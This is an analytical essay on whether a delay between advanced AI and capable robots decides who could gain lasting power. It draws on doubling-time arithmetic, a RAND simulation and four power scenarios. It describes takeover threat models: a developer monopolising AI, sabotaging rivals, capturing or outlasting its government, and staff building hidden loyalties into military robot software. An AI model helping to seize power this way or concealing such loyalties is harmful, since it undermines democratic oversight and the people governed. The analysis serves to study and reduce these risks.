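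The argument is weak because it assumes that everyone suffers equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the rest of the world's fell only from 40 to 30, the leader would have 40% of the total and could no longer outgrow the others. Which side suffers more depends on who makes the scarce parts, and in robotics China depends less on others than the United States does. This objection is therefore stronger against an American lead than a Chinese one, and the advantage goes to whoever already owns a complete supply chain, as the gate claim predicts.

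### Copying as an equaliser

Technological diffusion, the spread of technology by trade, copying or theft, is the objection Davidson finds hardest to answer. Followers can copy what a leader had to invent, which is partly why Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. Diffusion has already happened with AI. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks that graph alone made the model much easier to reproduce. Followers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, and take apart any robot they can buy.

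The leading country's own companies would do much of the work of spreading its technology, because they would earn more by selling abroad. Most of the factories and workers that an American developer could use to make robots are in other countries. If its AI ran a German factory, the robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation that those robots built. Other countries would learn something from each sale, but no single company would lose enough from that to stop selling. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many of these sales and accept slower growth in the meantime.

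Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. It might come from a small group that had seized the government, or from a bloc that wanted to keep authoritarian countries behind and extended today's controls on AI chips. American policy in 2026 is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, the White House asks whether AI could split the world economy as the Industrial Revolution did, and says that the administration seeks global dominance through technology exports. Exports bring in money and customers, but they also spread technology.

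Copying wouldn't help every country equally. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that people in richer countries use Anthropic's Claude much more. Use in Singapore was 4.6 times what would be expected from its population, compared with 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. A country also needs factories to use a copied design. Diffusion would therefore mainly help other industrial powers stay competitive, while poorer countries could fall behind all of them.

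### Could a lead of months be enough?

Kokotajlo disagrees with Davidson about how technology would spread, arguing that people copy at human speed however fast the leader invents. If AI made one country's progress 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress, and a German engineer who took months to understand an American robot would end up with an obsolete design. Spies would also have fewer people to recruit once AI systems did the research. Kokotajlo thinks China, or perhaps even a country as small as Israel, could outgrow everyone else from a lead of that size if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

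Davidson answered that the followers would also have AI, their own or the leader's, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing because it starts from a working product. The intelligence explosion would also slow down eventually. If factories still had years of growth ahead by then, other countries could catch up in AI and compete in industry. Firms such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, since they could wait a few months and sell to a rival instead.

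In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a lead of between four months and three years could be decisive if progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A company with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead if the rest of the world finds 100 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead if the rest of the world finds 1,000 a year. So when most progress is public, faster progress shortens a lead. His later reply to Davidson avoids this problem only because he assumes that the leader makes nearly all of the progress itself.

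*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, also starts the follower six months behind, but lets it gain from both its own research and the leader's. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so we can only guess whether the follower's own research or the leader's would matter more during one.

If industry doubles every year, a country six months ahead has 1.4 times as much of it as an otherwise equal rival, even if its science is decades ahead. To turn that science into a 64-fold industrial lead, the country would have to cut the doubling time to a month. Davidson and Kokotajlo both thought a leader could outgrow the rest of the world if it got more than half of all useful physical capital within about six months of the end of the intelligence explosion, but Davidson doubted that factories could double in under three months so soon. A long robotics lag makes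 Kokotajlo's scenario less likely, because rivals get the same AI before the robots arrive. A slower approach to the intelligence explosion would make it more likely, because robots would have more time to improve first.

### Sunlight beyond Earth

Even an enormous industrial lead could be temporary. Suppose two countries both double their industrial output every year, and one is two years ahead, so it produces four times as much as its rival. When the leader runs out of energy or new technology and stops growing, the rival keeps growing and catches up two years later.

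Davidson argues that a leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle increase its output about a billionfold, or 30 doublings. If each country took a share of the solar system in proportion to its output, a leader with 90% of the world economy would get 90% of the energy and keep it even after the others caught up in technology. If whoever arrived first could take nearly everything, a country with 60% of the world economy might end up with more than 90% of the energy.

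Davidson leaves open which of these is more likely. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it wouldn't physically stop them. Rival states could see the rockets leaving and would have a strong reason to send their own or attack the leader's. Nuclear deterrence would also still protect them at home, at least for a while. The argument depends on automated industry even more than the rest of Davidson's case does, because human crews couldn't build solar collectors across the solar system. It is also the most speculative part of the case, and probably the only part in which a lead would be literally permanent.

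### One company against the world

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating research before anyone else, then keep it by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for helpful rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive work but hardly any of its factories.

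Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly output. Even a trillion dollars a year wouldn't buy enough of it, so the company would have to grow its own. Starting from $1 trillion, it needs 8.6 doublings to pass $400 trillion. The rest of the world won't stand still, though, and the time this takes depends on how fast everyone else grows:

| Company's capital doubles | Rest of the world doesn't grow | Rest doubles every 2 years | Rest doubles every year |
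| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every month | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Every 3 months | 2 years 2 months | 2 years 6 months | 2 years 11 months |
| Every year | 8 years 8 months | 17 years 3 months | Never |

If the company doubles in size every month, its rivals' growth hardly matters. If it doubles every year, which is closer to the estimates for early automated industry, it would have to keep its monopoly on AI for nearly nine years to catch up, even if nobody else built anything. If others used similar robots and also doubled every year, they would stay 400 times as large as the company.

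The size of the target matters much less than the doubling time. If half of the $400 trillion is houses and shops that can't help build factories, the company needs only one fewer doubling. If it starts with $250 billion instead of $1 trillion, it needs two more.

Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely to come soon after AI matched people at cognitive work. He later added that the time should be counted from the end of the intelligence explosion, when the company would have much better AI to design its robots, and that this makes the scenario more plausible. A company would also have an advantage over a country, since a single management can refuse every sale from which its rivals would learn too much.

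But the company would have to build its factories somewhere, and the government there could intervene. In June 2026 the US government took three days to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A company whose factories were doubling every month would be far more alarming, yet officials would have to ignore it for most of a year for its lead to become permanent. If the factories doubled every year instead, officials would have to ignore it through at least two presidential elections. A company could avoid this problem if the government protected it or if it had captured the government, but then it would need a state's power as well as its own.

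### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models a leader and a follower and asks whether the gap between them closes or widens, rather than whether one country could outgrow all the others. The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, how widely it deploys that AI, its hardware and its ordinary capital, which together determine the gap in income.

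Each advantage tends to fade as the follower copies and invests, but the advantages can also feed one another. In the deployment flywheel, companies learn from using AI, which makes it better, and better AI gets used more widely. Let *b* be how strongly deployment improves AI and *r* how strongly better AI increases deployment. If the lead in quality fades at a rate *a* and the lead in deployment at a rate *d*, the gap widens when

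*br* > *ad*

If both leads fade at 0.2 a year, *ad* is 0.04. If *b* and *r* are each 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If each is 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though its technology keeps leaking.

The hardware-reinvestment moat matters when a shortage of hardware limits deployment. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, deploys more AI, learns from it and earns still more. If *m* is how strongly a lead in income increases the lead in hardware, and the hardware lead fades at a rate *h*, the gap widens when investment adjusts quickly and

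*bm* > *a*(*h* − *m*)

With *a* and *h* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.05, *b* has to exceed 0.6. If the leader reinvests twice as strongly, raising *m* to 0.1, *b* only has to exceed 0.2. Slow investment delays the divergence but can't prevent it if the flywheel is strong enough.

A hardware shortage can also hold a leader back. One of Sytsma's illustrations, a "stable gap", sets *b* at 0.2, *r* at 0.4, *m* at 0.05 and every rate of fading at 0.15. The gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. With plenty of hardware, the flywheel would widen the gap, since *b* times *r* (0.08) is more than the fading rate squared (0.0225).

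### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with either fast or slow investment.

The leader and follower converged in about a fifth of the runs. In 39% to 62% of all runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower, which would take a growth difference of about 26 percentage points a year. In the remaining runs the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made 100-fold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two converged.

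These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend heavily on the ranges. In 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, a lead in AI quality directly added to its own growth, as in an intelligence explosion. The range for that effect is −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of all runs. Nearly four-fifths of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 82 of the roughly 1,500 others, or about one in 18. All but two of the 82 came from the hardware moat.

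In the model, an economic lead can become decisive without an intelligence explosion, but this is uncommon within 20 years. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter essay with the same title, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one. He compares AI with Britain's early lead in machinery, which other countries copied despite British efforts to stop them. He adds that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that nearly matched American models in January 2025, closed a gap in capability but not in infrastructure.

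Sytsma also tested what a follower could do about it. In the more effective policy, the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, then tries to slow both its AI research and its expansion of hardware, for instance by restricting supplies. This table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that the policy kept from happening within the 20 years:

| Strength of the policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
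| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

A policy works better if it starts before the leader is five times as rich. With an intelligence explosion, a strong policy that started early prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps instead of an eighth. Sytsma concludes that how early a policy starts may matter more than how strong it is, because a small gap has had less time to compound. The benefit of starting early is less clear without an intelligence explosion, where a strong policy worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. The figures in the right-hand column rest on only about 80 runs, and some of the gaps counted as prevented may only have been delayed past year 20.

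A follower also needs something to withhold. Japan could slow a leader that needed its gears, as China could with its magnets, but most countries have nothing similar. Even Japan and China would have to act while the leader still looked like an ordinary competitor, and they would lose export income by doing so.

The model doesn't test the robotics lag. Its hardware consists of computing power, data centres and energy, with no separate stock of robots. It also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, including manual workers, from the start of each run. An appendix drops this assumption and finds that a lead in deployment could then matter more or less for income, depending on how much AI each side already uses. But it still doesn't distinguish writing software from laying bricks. To test the gate claim, the model would need a stock of robots that starts near zero, a date when they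 become good enough to replace manual workers, and a follower that begins with more factories than the leader.

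## Which actors gain if robots arrive late

A long robotics lag hurts a frontier developer because it gives other developers time to copy its models and governments time to act against it. If the lag is short, both may be too late. Who gains depends on how long the lag is compared with how fast rivals and governments move.

### Three durations

Suppose three periods begin when one developer's AI matches people at nearly all remote work. The developer's software lead, *L*, ends when a rival has AI about as good. Its build-up, *P*, ends when it owns enough automated industry to outproduce everyone else. The state's response time, *S*, ends when a government notices the build-up and acts.

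The build-up consists of the robotics lag, *R*, and the time the developer's factories then need to multiply:

*P* = *R* + *D* × log₂(*W*/*K*)

Here *D* is the doubling time, *K* is the physical capital the developer starts with, and *W* is the capital everyone else owns. In Forethought's calculation for a single company, *K* is $1 trillion and *W* is $400 trillion, so the company needs 8.6 doublings to match everyone else. Treating *W* as fixed understates how long the developer would need, since other people would be building too.

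What happens depends on which of the three periods ends first:

| | Lead outlasts the build-up | Rivals catch up during the build-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State acts too late | Developer passes the gate alone | Developer needs an industrial partner |
| State acts in time | Developer needs the state's consent | Rivals and the state stop the developer |

An industrial partner shortens the build-up by adding factories. With 16 times as much starting capital from the partner, the developer would need four fewer doublings. A friendly state removes the threat of intervention and can also lengthen the lead by keeping chips and models from rivals. A developer with neither enough lead nor enough time would need both kinds of help, and might end up as the junior partner.

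Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that a lead over other countries might realistically be 12 months, rather than four or six. Theft could end that lead sooner. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies assume Chinese spies have probably already got in and could take anything they wanted.

The build-up is likely to take longer than that. Forethought points out that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it is trained, but would need years to build millions of a new robot. Robot efficiency also improves more slowly, doubling perhaps every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

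The state's response time is the hardest to estimate. In June 2026 the US government restricted two public models within three days, but it might not know about a model that a company kept to itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that the labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. But factories are much harder to hide than models, so officials who missed the breakthrough could still notice a company buying up car plants.

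### Four scenarios

These scenarios put numbers on the three durations. Factories double every month in the short-lag scenario, which assumes that much better AI designs them, and every year in the others:

| Scenario | Robotics lag | Software lead | Build-up | State's response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short lag, long lead | 6 months | 2 years | 15 months | 18 months |
| Long lag, short lead | 5 years | 6 months | 13 years 8 months | 18 months |
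| Long lag, developer owns industry | 5 years | 1 year | 11 years 8 months | 18 months |
| Long lag, head of state controls developer | 5 years | 2 years | 6 years 7 months | Does not apply |

The next table ranks four groups in the developer's own country by how likely each would be to get its way if they all wanted different things. Each entry gives the rank before and after large-scale physical automation. "Military" means officers and soldiers acting apart from the head of state, and "industrial firms" means those the developer doesn't own. The ranks are judgements, and the relative order matters more than the exact places.

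| Group | Short lag, long lead | Long lag, short lead | Long lag, developer owns industry | Long lag, head of state controls developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | 3 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 3 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Head of state | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Military | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 2 → 4 |
| Industrial firms | 4 → 4 | 3 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 3 |

### Short lag, long lead

In this scenario, only the developer passes the gate, with three months to spare. It spends the first six months improving robots and acquiring $1 trillion of plants and machines. Kokotajlo's interview with Rodriguez describes how it might do this. The company would buy car factories or partner with their owners, and pay millions of people to work in special economic zones while AI coached them by phone. It would need machine tools and ore-processing equipment as well as robots.

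The timing of any intervention would matter a great deal, because most of the growth comes at the end. In month 9 the developer has $8 trillion of capital, and a government could probably still take it over. In month 12 it has $64 trillion, about a sixth as much as everyone else combined, and by month 15 it has more than all of them.

The result depends on the developer's industrial capital growing very quickly. With a six-month lag and a state that needs 18 months, that capital has to double about every six weeks or faster. If the state needs only a year, the capital has to double every three weeks. Estimates of the doubling time for early automated industry are one to three years, so this scenario requires AI that improves manufacturing far beyond today's methods almost at once.

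Before automation, the head of state and the military rank highest because they can shut down the AI developer by force. The developer comes third, above industrial firms, which can't compete without its AI. After automation, the developer rises to first because it no longer needs anyone else's workers or factories and can make its own weapons. The head of state and the military each drop a place, but they stay above the industrial firms because they still have human soldiers and perhaps nuclear weapons. The industrial firms remain last because the developer can now make whatever they sell.

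Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI (AI that can do the work people do) would decide what happened next for the whole world. Whether to hand its models to political leaders would be its own choice. This argument fits the developer's position in month 15 well. It fits month 9 only if the developer could hold off its own government by persuasion or sabotage, because it wouldn't yet have the machines to do so by force.

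A lag as short as six months would surprise most forecasters. Cotra and Lee discuss a harder target, AI that needs no people at all. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving. Cotra thinks it could arrive well within ten years, but even that timeline easily allows a lag of several years.

### Long lag, short lead

If rivals catch up after six months, the developer loses its lead four and a half years before the robots are ready. By then several companies sell AI that can run a factory, so none of them can charge much for it. The government also has years to write rules, demand access to the models or take over a developer that worries it. Rivals and the state both stop the developer long before it could build enough industry to gain lasting power.

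The developer ranks last both before and after automation because its customers can switch to another model. Industrial firms rise from third to second because robots free them from strikes and the government now depends on them for weapons and spare parts. The military falls from second to third because the head of state needs fewer soldiers, so a refusal to obey matters less. The head of state stays first and becomes more secure.

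This ranking and those for the other two long-lag scenarios assume that the head of state controls the automated forces. If generals held the control codes, the military would rise to first place instead of falling.

### Long lag, developer owns industry

A developer that already owns factories can expand before robots arrive. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of industry and doubles this every two and a half years with human workers. It has $4 trillion when the robots arrive, which saves it two years. Even if its industry then doubles every year and nobody else builds anything, it needs almost seven more years to outproduce the rest of the world. If everyone else's industry also doubles every year, it never outproduces them.

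Owning industry does much more to help a developer survive the loss of its software lead. When rivals catch up after a year, the developer still has plants, trained staff and robots that produce data. Elon Musk's companies come closest to this today.

Before automation, the developer ranks third. Its AI and factories together put it ahead of other industrial firms, but the state could still seize its plants. After automation, it rises to second because the army and other companies use its robots and rely on its software updates. Other industrial firms rise from fourth to third because they too no longer depend on workers, and the state needs what they make. The military falls from second to fourth because robots replace soldiers, and private firms build and maintain the robots.

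The head of state stays first only if the government uses the five years to get control of the robots' updates, or to buy from several suppliers, before it relies on the machines. If one company could change all of an army's robots overnight, that company would rank first instead.

### Long lag, head of state controls developer

The state's response time doesn't apply when the state itself is driving the build-up. The state also starts with far more industry than a company could buy. A country with a quarter of the world's capital has $100 trillion and needs to pass the $300 trillion that everyone else owns. That takes 1.6 doublings, or 19 months if industry doubles every year. The single company would need 8 years and 8 months, so controlling an existing industrial country gives a head start of about seven years.

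The head of state probably can't turn this into world domination, though. The two-year software lead runs out three years before the robots arrive, so other large countries can automate at about the same time. If industry doubles at the same rate in all of them, a country that starts with a quarter of the world's industry will still have a quarter.

Ruling one country is much easier, because the head of state already has an army and doesn't need to outproduce anyone. The hard part is keeping soldiers, police and officials obedient for five years, until machines can replace them. So before automation the military ranks second, followed by industrial firms, whose workers can strike. The developer ranks last because it has lost its independence and has no factories to use as leverage.

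Afterwards, the military drops to last because it can no longer refuse orders. The developer rises to second because its staff write the software that runs the army and could build hidden loyalties into it. The developer keeps this position only until the head of state replaces those staff with AI as well. Industrial firms stay third. They no longer have workers who might resist a seizure, but the government still needs their plants to run smoothly.

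### Losing the AI race and winning the industrial one

A long lag could also change which country comes out ahead. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether they could lose the race to advanced AI but win the race to industrial dominance.

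MacAskill and Moorhouse had already given two reasons in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. An authoritarian government might reinvest more of what its country produces, because it can hold down consumption. It might also be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

Reinvestment could make a large difference. By Binder's estimates, an automated economy doubles roughly every year if it reinvests everything and every 20 months if it reinvests half. Suppose a democracy reinvests half and starts two years before an authoritarian rival that reinvests everything:

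| Years since the democracy started | Democracy | Rival that starts the same size | Rival that starts twice the size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 | 18 | 32 | 64 |

The rival of equal size catches up three years after it starts, while the one that begins with twice as much industry needs only six months. China has roughly that advantage over the United States, whose share of the world's manufacturing fell from nearly 25% in 2000 to about 15% in 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Manufacturing's Missing Revolution*. A UN agency projects that the American share will be 11% in 2030 and that China's may reach 45%.

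China's approach to AI also suits a long delay before robots arrive. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China accepts being somewhat behind at the frontier and concentrates on spreading cheap models widely. The paper describes China as the likely default supplier of infrastructure for AI in the physical world, especially in developing countries that want to build up manufacturing.

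The weakest part of the argument is the gap in reinvestment. No government can reinvest everything, because people have to eat. Democracies have also cut consumption sharply in major wars. Binder expects competition to push whoever controls the machines into reinvesting most of their output under any form of government. If both countries in the example reinvested everything, the rival that started the same size would remain a quarter as large as the democracy.

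LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) points out that the first countries to industrialise were liberal, and argues that property rights and freedom of contract made their growth possible. Investors build more when they don't expect a ruler to take their factories. These rights may matter less when a government can order its own machines to build. China has also industrialised very quickly under one-party rule.

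A reader of Forethought's podcast argued that AI might replace prices as a way to calculate what an economy should make, but that prices also reveal what people want, which a planner can't easily find out otherwise. Not knowing this would be a serious handicap in supplying consumers, but it would matter much less to a government whose main aim was to build more factories and weapons.

The industrial race also depends on the AI race. A country that lost the race to advanced AI would have to copy, steal or buy it before its factories could run without people. It would probably have time to do so if robots arrived five years after advanced AI. But if they arrived after only six months and the leader was two years ahead in software, the leader's robots would already be multiplying while the other country still lacked the AI.

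The United States might make up for a rival's industrial lead on Earth with a lead in space. A Forethought podcast episode (2026) discusses this possibility and suggests that SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rockets can't replace steelworks in the early years, but the launch advantage could become important if industry began to expand beyond Earth.

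There is a good case that a long lag helps China, but a much weaker one that it helps authoritarian states in general. China's advantage comes mostly from factories and suppliers it already has. Most other authoritarian countries have few of either, and a high savings rate wouldn't quickly give a poor dictatorship a robotics industry.

### Countries with scarce parts

Smaller industrial countries could benefit from a lag too. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that countries without frontier models should hold on to the physical bottlenecks AI companies depend on. If an AI designs a medicine, someone still has to test it and build the plant that makes it, and the same is true of robots and weapons. He thinks Europeans, Japanese and South Koreans are good at this sort of work and could use it to create some mutual dependence with the United States.

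Leicht also suggests that countries offer to build data centres quickly in return for the same access to models that American customers get. AI companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting those countries off. His interviewer, Tom Reed, doubts that this would help in an emergency, when the companies might be powerless against their own government. Leicht accepts that the deals mainly protect ordinary commercial access and that access to the most sensitive models would also require shared security standards.

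A country that withholds a scarce part lengthens the build-up. If a developer had to spend two years making its own precision gears, its software lead might end before it finished. This leverage is greatest early in the lag, because it shrinks as AI gets better at designing substitutes. It also tends to give the country a say in decisions rather than dominance, since a country that makes only gears can't outproduce anyone.

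### Does a lag reduce the danger or only move it?

The head of state ranks first before automation in all four scenarios, and still ranks first afterwards in the three with a long lag. A critic of the gate claim could say that a late arrival of robots merely changes who could become a dictator. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson says that AI companies could use superintelligence to undermine democracy, and that governments could take over the same systems for authoritarian purposes.

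A longer lag reduces the total danger unless the head of state's chance of taking lasting power rises by more than the company leader's falls. Suppose that with a short lag, a company leader has a 10% chance and a head of state has a 5% chance, for a total of 15%. A long lag cuts the company leader's chance to 2%. If the head of state's chance rises to 10%, most of the danger now comes from the government, but the total falls to 12%. The total would rise only if the head of state's chance went above 13%.

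It could rise that far because a head of state would have years to use cheap AI labour for forms of democratic backsliding that don't require robots.

In a democracy, though, a lag would force a would-be dictator to keep depending on people for several years. A five-year lag includes at least one American presidential election. A president who meant to stay in power regardless would have to win it, or get human officials and soldiers to help overturn it. The legislature would also have time to decide whose orders military robots should follow. These protections would do little if nobody used the time, but a company leader with a 15-month build-up might never have to face them.

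A delay in the arrival of robots does less to protect people who already live under a dictator. The ruler needs no coup and faces no election, so the delay only postpones the day when soldiers and workers lose their remaining influence. But the regime could fall during those several extra years.

A late arrival of robots more clearly lowers the risk of one person ruling the world than the risk of dictatorship in one country. A long lag between advanced AI and robots gives several states time to copy the AI and start automating at about the same time. This could produce an arms race or several permanent dictatorships, but it makes a single winner less likely.

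### Influence before robots

The other objection is that a developer doesn't have to beat the state if it first wins influence over the government. Forethought warns in its research on coups that people with exclusive access to the best AI could build up power gradually and attempt a coup only once they were strong enough. This could happen while robots were still unreliable at simple physical tasks.

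A developer could also make itself hard to do without. Forethought imagines a company that fights antitrust cases in court, tells politicians that any disruption would badly damage the economy, and tries to make the government rely too heavily on its services. Weaker states would be in a worse position. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that AI firms could cut off their access to models or computing power in a dispute over taxes, for example.

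This kind of influence slows the state's response. In the short-lag scenario, a three-month delay could decide the outcome, because a developer that delayed government action from month 12 to month 15 would have finished its build-up by then.

If the lag is long, the same influence must far outlast the software lead that produced it. A company whose rivals catch up after six months can't keep officials dependent for another four and a half years just by having the best model. It would have to turn its early advantage into something lasting, such as legal privileges, loyal officials or control of systems that are hard to replace. This is a real possibility, since companies have done it before with much less impressive products.

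The objection therefore makes the gate claim less useful for predicting who wins. The developer could choose the eventual winner, or become the power behind one, years before anyone had a robot army, but its position would not be safe until the robots arrived. If it fell out with the president before then, soldiers and police would probably side with the president. If they fell out afterwards, the result would depend on who controlled the robots' software, and the developer would have had years to secure that control.
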